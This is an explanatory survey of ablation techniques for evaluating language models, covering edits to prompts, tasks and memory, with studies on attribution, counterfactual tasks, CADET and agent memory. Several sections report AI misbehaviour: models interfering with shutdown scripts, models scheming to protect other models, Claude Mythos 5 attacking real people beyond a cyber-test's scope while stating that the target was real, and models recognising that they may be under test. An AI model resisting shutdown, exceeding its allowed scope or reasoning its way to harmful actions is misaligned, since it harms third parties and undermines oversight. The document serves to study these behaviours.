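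Two other projects reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one source at a time. *AttriBoT (2024)* approximates the scores with shortcuts such as replacing the original model with a smaller one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution (2026)* studies how many model calls are enough to guarantee a good approximation of all the scores at once. Neither solves the problem of duplicates, which also affects exact leave-one-out scores.

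Knowledge from training also remains a problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four well-known attribution methods on information that was in both the prompt and the model's weights. The scores were unreliable, and even adapted versions of the methods could not tell the two sources apart.

### CHIVE: automated experiments on prompts

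ContextCite can only delete text, and someone has to choose which answer to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause.

It first collects 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes/no question that defines it. The question then stays fixed, so nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit the results. An investigating agent, also Opus 4.6, runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response, and the agent compares how often the behaviour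 occurs.

Finally, an independent judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. It checks whether the question captures the behaviour, whether each edit matches its description and whether the experiments isolate the proposed cause. For evaluation data, the researchers averaged five scores and kept investigations that reached 8. The judge did not run the investigation, but it is the same model as the investigator, so the two may share blind spots. This matters less because the measured rates do not depend on the judge's opinion.

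One investigation concerned Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Renaming them "multiplier" and "offset" also suppressed the error, but "upper" and "lower" still triggered it. This last pair serves as a control, showing that renaming removes the error only when the new names don't suggest a range.

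In another case, a user asked about the goals of people who stream on the website Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The name was also the default setting of a different tool described in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. Gemma had therefore copied the name from the prompt, rather than choosing a famous streamer as a typical example.

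### Can reading activations replace the experiment?

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a test of interpretability tools. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by no more than 15. They left out the cases in between, which made sampling noise less likely to produce a wrong label. They also removed claims whose edits changed several things at once or whose results did not replicate, leaving 1,294 claims about Gemma.

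Some predictors could also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. The third tool was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. The scores below give the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

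| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same for a second model under study, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the researchers varied the number of tool calls or had another AI spend a night improving the instructions.

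The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only three of 479 sampled true claims. The predictor therefore had to guess the causal link from associations, much as it could from the transcript.

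In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this result. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. The selection also favoured behaviours that a clean prompt edit could explain, whereas developers tend to use these tools when no such edit is available. Developers often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it regarded bypassing a restriction as legitimate, but the test did not cover beliefs.

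The test also excluded tools that change activations, because using them would have come close to running the experiment. All three tools read activations, so the result doesn't cover methods that analyse the weights. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular quirk. In those models, the quirk tends to show up as something absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already.

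The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. That seems right, since a model's belief that a restriction was illegitimate matters to a developer mainly if the model would have acted differently without that belief, which is a counterfactual claim.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model's training set had roughly 40,000 examples, and each example contained one of the model's own transcripts, a claim about an edit and the correct answer, yes or no.

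The training also improved performance on a task it had not included. The researchers showed each model a moral dilemma with the user's opinion attached, along with the model's answer, which agreed with the user. They asked whether the answer would have changed without the opinion. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less. It went from answering yes in 0% of the cases where the opinion had mattered to 11%, and it never answered yes where the opinion hadn't mattered.

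On new investigations, both trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so accurate prediction does not show that the models examined their own internal states. The researchers also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

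### Shutdown resistance or unclear instructions?

Context ablation can also help decide between explanations of worrying behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of problems. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models still interfered when the prompt included the words "allow yourself to be shut down".

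The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because the prompt contained two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without specifying which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, also from 2025, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers explicitly stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

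The model's resistance to shutdown disappears when the order becomes explicit. This rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction, at least for this model in this set-up, but it does not show that ambiguity was the whole cause. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not give this enough weight to disobey an explicit order, which would also explain the result.

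The edit cannot distinguish between these explanations because it made the instruction both clearer and stronger. An evaluator could instead leave the shutdown instruction unchanged and remove the reason to resist, for example by stating that another program will finish the remaining problems. If the model then stopped resisting, it had probably been trying to finish the task. If it continued, self-preservation would become more plausible. Palisade's researchers attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks and do not claim that the models want to survive.

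Google DeepMind researchers have also compared prompts with and without language stressing the importance of the goal. Without it, the risk of a model scheming or sabotaging something to preserve itself fell to almost nothing, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that its prompts contained no such language, and models in its experiments still protected other models from shutdown. Emphasis on the goal may therefore explain why models act to preserve themselves, but it isn't necessary for them to protect other models.

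### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and it had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it targeted the maintainer of an unrelated software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

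Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated responses and no internet access.

Partway through the task, the model received a summary of its own earlier work, which the researchers had edited. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" in every version, then made between 0 and 16 further edits. Some edits added statements that the maintainer was real, unrelated to the exercise and outside its scope. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. For each number of edits, the researchers ran the model 25 times and counted the runs in which it continued the attack or prepared for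 one. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer.

After about four edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

A lack of information therefore cannot explain the behaviour, since the facts were in the prompt and the model could use them to answer a question. The model also did not simply ignore the summary, since the prohibition changed its behaviour. But the section containing the prohibition also repeated that the targets were real and had its own heading at the end, so its prominence may have contributed to the effect. Putting the same facts under an equally prominent heading, without the prohibition, would separate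 the effect of the prohibition from that of prominence.

The result is also too imprecise to rule out an effect. Even 25 attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true attack rate as low as 86%. And when a model almost always attacks, an edit can weaken that tendency without visibly changing the rate.

The researchers favor motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which many real projects do. All the invalid reasons they identified supported that conclusion. As the attack went on in the runs with 16 edits, the model also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although its tool results mostly suggested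 that the maintainer was real.

The edits leave other explanations open. They changed the evidence available to the model but could not control what it concluded from that evidence, so it may still have believed during the attack that the maintainer was simulated. The summary also still listed further steps of the attack, which the model may have continued simply because they were listed. Removing those steps from the summary would test this. Mythos 5 is less likely to have attacked because it recognised the replay as a simulation. It considered in only 9% of runs that its tool results might be simulated, though its written reasoning may not reveal everything that affected its behaviour.

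Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would harm a real person. For Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, this result depended on the question, and the gap between what they said and what they did was clear when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. It may be safer than the earlier models, or better at recognising tests. To find out which, an evaluator would have to remove the signs of a test from the prompt while keeping the opportunity to attack.

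## Task ablation, or changing the task or one of its steps

A task ablation keeps the material in the prompt the same and changes what the model has to do with it. Suppose the prompt says that the user's appointment has moved from Tuesday to Thursday and that the user flies out on Saturday. The user asks how many days after the appointment the flight leaves, and the assistant gives the right answer, two, in 60% of runs. That score doesn't reveal whether the assistant takes the wrong day for the appointment or miscounts. An evaluator can find out more by changing the task in one of three ways:

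| Change | New version | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a different question | "Which day is my appointment?" | Whether the assistant finds the day when it doesn't have to count |
| Change the rule | "Include the day of the appointment in the count" (answer: three) | Whether it follows the stated rule or its usual one |
| Supply or corrupt a step | Add "The appointment is on Thursday", or "on Tuesday" | How many of its errors depend on that step |

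### A different question about the same material

Two questions usually differ in difficulty, so a gap between their scores can have many causes. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) therefore varies the data as well as the question. Its questions range from looking up one cell to reasoning in several steps, and models answer them about an original database and about a copy with altered facts. For GPT-5.4 Mini, altering the facts did not change accuracy on lookups, but lowered it by 10 percentage points on mid-level questions and by 19 points on the hardest.

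Difficulty alone would have lowered accuracy on both databases. The widening gap suggests that the model can read an altered value but falls back on what it learned in training when it has to combine several. Stronger models relied less on their training. On the hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 95% with the original facts and 89% with the altered ones.

A hard question is less informative without such a comparison. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) asked models to reconstruct how a chess position could have arisen under the ordinary rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to give the required final answer in 22 of 24 attempts, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope suggests that the model had seen few worked explanations of such problems, but the problems may simply be hard. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the model on equally hard chess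 problems of a familiar kind.

### A different rule in the same form

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, created what they called counterfactual tasks by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks while keeping the general procedure for solving them. One was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. A model that has learned how to add and carry should manage both bases, while one that has memorised sums will manage only base 10. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 98% of the sums right in base 10 and 39% in base 9.

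GPT-4 might have misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers added a comprehension check, a much easier question that has a different answer under the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the gap.

Another possibility is that base 9 is harder because sums in a smaller base have more digits on average. Wu and colleagues concede that they can't fully exclude this. But by that reasoning base 8 should be harder still, and in their tests GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. Base 8 is more common in text, which suggests that familiarity is the cause.

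The low score also depended on the prompt. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88% of the base-9 sums right. A test with a changed rule therefore measures what a model does with a particular prompt, and an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do has to try several prompts.

Later models have the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Rules that contradicted familiar facts cut the larger model's accuracy from 75% to 41% and the smaller one's from 64% to 36%. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, open-ended questions about the consequences of a changed premise. No model came close to a perfect score, and the models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where consequences tend to follow from stable mechanisms.

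### Concept-preserving and concept-changing edits

A drop in performance after a rule change is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of an edit that should make no difference. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, distinguish concept-preserving edits, which change a task's surface features but keep the relation that determines the solution, from concept-changing edits, which alter that relation and leave the rest as similar as possible.

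They illustrate the difference with three puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In the first puzzle, coloured pixels drop down their columns. The second has a grey background, but the pixels drop in the same way, so a solver that has learned the rule should still succeed. In the third, connected pixels drop as a single object, so the solver needs a different rule.

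Evaluators need both edits that preserve the concept and edits that change it. A model that ignores the edited feature will pass every concept-preserving test, and a model whose answers change after any edit will seem to detect changes of concept. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what the concept is, because swapping colours preserves it in the falling-pixel puzzles but changes it in a puzzle where an object's colour determines what it does.

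Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited 279 competition problems in two ways, changing as little of the text as possible. The original solution method still worked after the simple edits but not after the hard ones. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of those with simple edits and 78% of those with hard edits.

One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people, picked at random from ten around a table, are sitting in consecutive seats. It is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are picked in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 runs. In about three of those errors, it treated the new condition as the old one.

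The hard edits also made the problems more difficult, so the fall in accuracy from 95% to 78% reflects both ordinary mistakes and the misuse of a remembered method. To separate them, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. The sample is small and the attributions depend on the readers' judgement, but they are better evidence of memorisation than the fall in accuracy.

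### CADET: three states for every step

Changing a rule affects the whole task, so an evaluator has to intervene on individual steps to find out where a model goes wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, introduced a benchmark called CADET for this purpose. It divides ten tasks that involve images or video into 46 unit tasks with more than 33,000 questions. The researchers tested 12 models.

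Each task has a structural causal model with one variable, Xᵢ, for each unit task. Xᵢ is 1 if the model being tested gets unit task i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The direct causes of Xᵢ are the variables for its prerequisites, the unit tasks whose results unit task i needs. The last variable, Y, represents the overall task. In Dice Sum, for example, the model being tested has to find the dice, identify their top faces, count the dots on them and add up the numbers.

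The evaluator can put each prerequisite in one of three states: the prompt contains the correct answer (1), a wrong answer (0), or nothing about it (∅). The last two differ because a model that receives nothing may still work out the step correctly. A model's capability on a unit task is the probability that it succeeds when all the prerequisites are in the same state, a:

Cap(Xᵢ; a) = P(Xᵢ = 1 | do(all prerequisites of Xᵢ = a))

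Hu and colleagues call this natural capability when the model receives nothing, intrinsic capability when it receives correct answers, and resilience capability when it receives wrong ones. Intrinsic minus natural capability is the net gain from correct prerequisites. The errors that remain are those the model makes even with the right inputs. Averaged over the 12 models, the results were:

| Type of unit task | Natural | Intrinsic | Resilience |
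|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

In the first column, the models score lowest on cognitive tasks, which include counting, arithmetic and explaining causes. With correct prerequisites, these tasks have the second-highest score. More than half of the errors on them disappear, compared with little more than a quarter on spatial and temporal tasks. A developer who relied on the natural scores might try to improve the models' reasoning when much of the problem was in their perception.

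The four strongest models also had similar intrinsic scores on cognitive tasks (0.80 to 0.84), although their natural scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. Most of the difference in their natural scores therefore came from earlier steps.

These figures depend on how the researchers divided the tasks. Once a model has the number on every die, only addition is left, so a high intrinsic score on Dice Sum is weak evidence of reasoning ability in general. Hu and colleagues don't claim that their lists of prerequisites are complete, and they define intrinsic capability relative to those lists.

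### Necessity and sufficiency of a single step

The capability scores change all the prerequisites at once. To measure the contribution of one, CADET adapts two of Pearl's counterfactual quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a model which succeeded with a correct step would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a model which failed without the step would have succeeded with it. Both concern what would have happened in a particular run, which nobody can observe, so Hu and colleagues calculate lower bounds from success rates. For a change in step i between a better state a and a worse state a′, the bounds are

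N = max{0, [P(Y=1 | do(all = a)) − P(Y=1 | do(i = a′, rest = a))] / P(Y=1 | do(all = a))}

S = max{0, [P(Y=1 | do(i = a, rest = a′)) − P(Y=1 | do(all = a′))] / [1 − P(Y=1 | do(all = a′))]}

"All" means all the prerequisites of Y, and "rest" means all except i. The N-Score is the share of successes lost when one step gets worse and the others stay good. The S-Score is the share of failures repaired when one step gets better and the others stay as they were. One can also compare the states in the opposite order, for instance to see whether a wrong answer is better than none.

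In one task, the model has to put images from several cameras in chronological order. Its accuracy was 0.27 without help and 0.65 when the prompt supplied the answer to one step, about the camera's viewpoint. The S-Score is

(0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.38 / 0.73 ≈ 0.52

This is a lower bound because the help may also cause failures in attempts that would have succeeded without it. If 27 of 100 attempts would succeed without help and 65 would succeed with it, at most 27 of the 65 successes would have happened anyway. The help therefore turned at least 38 of the 73 failures into successes. If it also made all 27 of the original successes fail, it turned 65 of the 73 failures into successes. The probability of sufficiency thus lies between 38/73, or 0.52, and 65/73, or 0.89. It is exactly 0.52 if the help never causes a failure, an assumption called monotonicity. The bound doesn't depend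 on how one treats sampling noise, so it holds on Beckers's view as well as Pearl's.

The two scores can differ widely because one tests a step by itself and the other tests it with the other steps supplied. In a task about counting notes in sheet music, supplying the correct answer to one perception step by itself repaired 51% to 59% of failures. Leaving out one of these answers while supplying the others turned only 4% to 16% of successes into failures, because the steps can partly replace one another. Replacing one correct answer with a wrong one was far more damaging, turning 27% to 73% of successes into failures.

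Across the tasks, supplying only the step with the highest S-Score gave 84% of the gain from supplying every step. This was often not the step the model did worst on. In tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the step with the highest S-Score gave 76% of the full gain, while supplying the model's weakest step gave 36%. Finding the step with the highest S-Score requires testing them all, which takes 12 runs per question for a task with five prerequisites. The 84% may be slightly too high, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

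### Is a supplied answer equivalent to one the model reached?

To apply these scores to the model's own steps, Hu and colleagues assume that supplying an answer is equivalent to the model's having reached it:

P(· | Xᵢ = x) = P(· | do(Aᵢ = x))

Here Aᵢ = x means that the prompt contains a correct (x = 1) or wrong (x = 0) answer to step i. They argue that nobody can reliably observe whether a model solved a step on the way to its final answer. The model's written reasoning may not reflect what it relied on, and it may answer differently when asked about the step separately. They conclude that putting the answer in the prompt is the only dependable way to set the step's state.

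That is a good reason to measure the effect of injection, but supplying the viewpoint isn't equivalent to having the model infer it. A model may infer the viewpoint because the images are clear, which also makes the other steps easier. It may pick up useful information along the way that a supplied answer leaves out. It can also give a supplied answer less or more weight than its own.

Much of CADET does not depend on the assumption. The capability scores are measured success rates, and because the evaluator decides when to supply an answer, the N- and S-Scores are valid bounds on the effect of supplying it. Hu and colleagues say that their metrics describe how a model responds to information in the prompt, not how it represents a step internally. The assumption is needed only to claim that a certain share of a model's unaided failures comes from its own mistakes at that step.

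When a correct answer concerned a location, the researchers also drew it on the image, but they gave wrong answers only in text. They tested the effect of the drawings on two models. Average accuracy was 0.53 without help, 0.71 with correct answers in text and 0.74 with the drawings as well, so the text accounted for most of the gain. The drawings mattered more for perception steps, whose S-Scores were much lower without them.

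Another approach is to corrupt a step in the model's own written reasoning, which is closer to the model making the mistake itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) did this to 7,691 correct solutions, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The edits included changing a "2" to a "7" and reversing a conclusion. The models then continued from the altered text, which produced 21,238 continuations to analyse. The effect of the written steps on the outcome depended on the difficulty of the task.

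### Why wrong answers sometimes help

On cognitive tasks, wrong prerequisites raised average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.45, and 10 of the 12 models did better with them than without any prerequisites. Hu and colleagues therefore don't assume monotonicity.

Wrong answers may help because the prompt also contains the question about the step, and the model can use the question to work out what to look for. When two models were given the questions alone, accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58 overall, so the questions help a little and may account for much of the benefit of wrong answers.

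For numerical steps, the researchers chose wrong answers close to the right one (within two when the right answer was five, for example), so a wrong answer of "six" still indicates roughly how large the right one is. Drawing wrong answers from the full range would show whether this matters. None of the wrong answers were modelled on a particular model's usual mistakes, so resilience capability doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its own errors.

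### Matched triples

A hint can change a model's behaviour through its content, or just because a new message has arrived. To separate these effects in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on simulated security tasks in matched triples of runs that shared the same generated task and settings. The baseline run got no extra message, the second got a placebo message with no useful guidance, and the third got a targeted hint. The placebo and the hint arrived at the same point and had the same number of bytes and lines.

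One task was meant to test whether an agent could find a value, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only six of 15 initial runs, and it succeeded in five of those. It failed the other nine without finding the value, so those failures are not evidence of poor retention.

The agent often kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring the others. The hint therefore explained which services used which protocol, but did not reveal the value or where to find it. In 87 usable pairs, the agent found the value 95% of the time with the hint and 66% of the time with the placebo. In 32 pairs, only one of the two runs found the value, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. If the hint's content had no effect, either run would be equally likely to be the successful one, and a split at least this uneven would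 occur about three times in a million.

Comparing the baseline with the placebo shows the effect of an extra message by itself. Among tasks with valid runs of both kinds, the agent found the value 73% of the time with no message and 65% with the placebo, so there is no sign that receiving a message helped. The hint's gain was 30 points over the placebo and 23 over the baseline. The gain did not extend to the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, for which the hint lowered the rate from 99% to 79%.

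Kim and Kim propose a similar design for testing whether an agent revises a mistaken belief. In one ARC-AGI game, the agent moves an object by controlling two endpoints, and it might mistakenly believe that the grey endpoint is fixed. The evaluator copies the game at that point and continues it in four ways: with evidence that contradicts the belief, evidence that confirms another of the agent's beliefs, irrelevant evidence, or no new evidence. Only the contradicting evidence should change the agent's belief about the grey endpoint. An agent that keeps clicking until something works may still win, but by searching rather than by revising its belief.

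## Memory ablation, or removing history, notes and reasoning

A memory ablation removes or alters what a model carries over from earlier and leaves the current question unchanged. If an evaluator deletes the user's message about an appointment and the assistant still answers "Thursday", the evaluator has to find out where else the day was stored. Apart from the weights, which ordinary use doesn't change, there are four places to check.

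### The four carriers

The carriers include the conversation history, external notes and written reasoning. Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and AI agents often keep it in the prompt for later steps.

The fourth carrier is cached internal state. For every token, a Transformer computes activations called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The software stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. A cache usually lasts no longer than a conversation, but *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes using saved caches as a personal assistant's long-term memory.

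Each carrier needs its own edit:

| Carrier | To remove the day | To falsify it | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Delete the user's message and the reply "Noted, Thursday" | Change both to Friday | The note saved from the original message |
| Notes | Put in an equally long note about parking | "Appointment: Friday" | The history and the reasoning |
| Reasoning | Delete "It's on Thursday now, so I'll send a reminder on Wednesday" | Change the days to Friday and Thursday | Whatever the assistant has already done |
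| Cached state | Recompute the later states with the message hidden | Insert states from a conversation about Friday | The later text |

The other carriers are hard to hold fixed because one often feeds another. If the evaluator deletes the message before the software has written its note, the note will be empty too. The evaluator should therefore let the software write the note, copy it, delete the message and then put the copy back. The notes should also stay frozen while the assistant answers test questions. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly freezes the agent's learned state before any query.

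Falsifying a note while the history is still available can give a misleading result. If the history gives the day as Thursday, the note gives Friday and the assistant answers "Thursday", the test shows only that the assistant follows the history when the two conflict. It might still use the note if the history were removed.

### Cutting the conversation history

The simplest way to remove history is to keep only the most recent part. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, with five models that played a potion-brewing game. The game had 12 practice trials, 144 learning trials and 32 test trials. In each learning trial, the model chose one of six potions, picked ingredients in order, and was told whether the recipe was right. In the test trials, the game assigned the potion and gave no feedback.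 Every prompt listed the earlier trials and their results, which were the model's only record of the recipes.

To test whether having a complete record made the models behave differently from people, the researchers reran the game with a window of 12, 24, 48 or 120 trials instead of all 188. Most models got fewer recipes right as the window shrank, but their choice of potions barely changed.

The fall in accuracy is evidence that the models had been using the older trials. Their stable choice of potions is not evidence that they remembered anything, because repeating the last choice requires a record of only one trial. Even with the full record, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous trial 93% of the time.

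In the test phase, the model's own answers can also carry information about the recipes. If the window holds the 12 latest trials, then from the thirteenth test trial onward it contains no feedback. But it still includes the model's answers, and each potion comes up four times in the test. A model that got a recipe right the first time could copy it later, after the trial that taught it the recipe had dropped out of the window. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to leave the test answers out of the window.

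Molinaro and colleagues call trimming the window a crude approximation of human memory limits. It is also a crude ablation because it shortens the prompt and removes everything before a certain point. In the appointment example, an evaluator could instead add unrelated conversation until the software drops the user's message, then compare the model's response with its response to an equally long prompt that still includes the message.

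### Notes that go unused and notes that mislead

An assistant may have a note in its prompt and make little use of it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested agents that store their experience both as raw records of earlier attempts and as condensed lessons. Altering the raw records lowered performance substantially, while altering or even removing the lessons often made little difference. Overlap between the lessons and the records might explain part of this result but not all of it, because agents that had only the lessons were still not very sensitive to changes in the lessons' meaning.

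Notes can also have too much influence. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, call it false memory when stored examples mislead an agent in a new situation, even if the examples are accurate. Their method, FAME, keeps the memory fixed and changes the query. In one test, the memory consists of six film reviews labelled positive or negative, and every positive one carries the tag "[!]". The query is a negative review with the tag or a positive one without it. In another test, the query is a tweet instead of a review. In a third, the stored examples follow an unusual convention in which higher version numbers mean older software, and the query is which of two versions is newer.

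FAME looks at the model's activations just before it answers and computes how far the new query moves them:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ)]

Here M₋ᵢ is the memory without its i-th example, qᵢ is the query from that example, q′ is the new query, N is the number of examples and h gives the activations. When the model should adapt, FAME checks whether the activations have moved far enough toward the other answer. When the model should continue as before, FAME checks whether they have left the region they occupy for ordinary queries.

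With a small Llama model, FAME ranked a random failure above a random success with probability 0.92 for reviews with the misleading tag, 0.97 for reviews without it, 0.87 for tweets and 0.76 for version numbers. The best alternative method scored between 0.65 and 0.79. Using only the size of the movement scored 0.08 on reviews with the misleading tag. It almost always ranked successes above failures there because the right answer requires a large movement.

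Tran and colleagues argue that answers alone cannot reveal false memory, since the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. This rules out confidence as a signal, but an evaluator who knows the right label can still see the errors. Neither the answers nor FAME can establish whether the memory caused those errors, because the memory never changes. The model might misread a sarcastic review whatever its memory contained. To test this, the evaluator would have to run the same query with the tags removed from the stored examples and see whether the error disappears.

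The term "false memory" also covers two opposite failures. The model follows its stored examples too closely with the tags, but neglects them with the version numbers and falls back on the usual convention. On harder benchmarks, adding more stored examples made the first failure more common and the second less common.

A similar test for the appointment would use six weekly notes that each record a Thursday appointment. The user then mentions that this week's is on Friday and later asks which day the appointment is. If the assistant answers "Thursday", the evaluator should repeat the test with notes in which the day varies. If the error disappears, it came from the pattern in the notes.

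### When an agent can lose its reasoning

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, removed earlier reasoning from the prompts of an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They kept its actions and their results. In one experiment, they restarted the agent from the same point in an office task with different parts of its reasoning:

| Reasoning kept | Score |
|---|---|
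| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

The latest reasoning was evidently enough. It may have been the only record of the current plan, or have summed up everything before it. How much deleting all the reasoning lowers the score is less certain, because in another comparison from an office task the score fell only from 0.872 to 0.815.

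Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning did not change its score of 0.759, but the agent then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning. It probably worked out part of its plan again from the code. An evaluator who looked only at the score would miss this, so a test for retention should also record how much the agent writes, how many steps it takes and what it looks up.

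A model can also recover a removed fact from its environment. When an error message was visible, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine runs. When the researchers hid the message, it ran the command again in all nine runs and got the same error, recovering information it had not retained. An assistant with access to the user's calendar could look up the appointment in the same way, so the evaluator has to disable the calendar or change the appointment's day in it.

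Across 80 tasks, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.718. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised it, to 0.680, although this removed very little information. Either any disturbance changes how the agent proceeds, or scores vary this much from run to run, so the first gain alone doesn't show that old reasoning is harmful. The random deletion is the right control here, and measured against it, the gain from deleting all earlier reasoning is about four points instead of nine.

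### Handwritten edits and resampled ones

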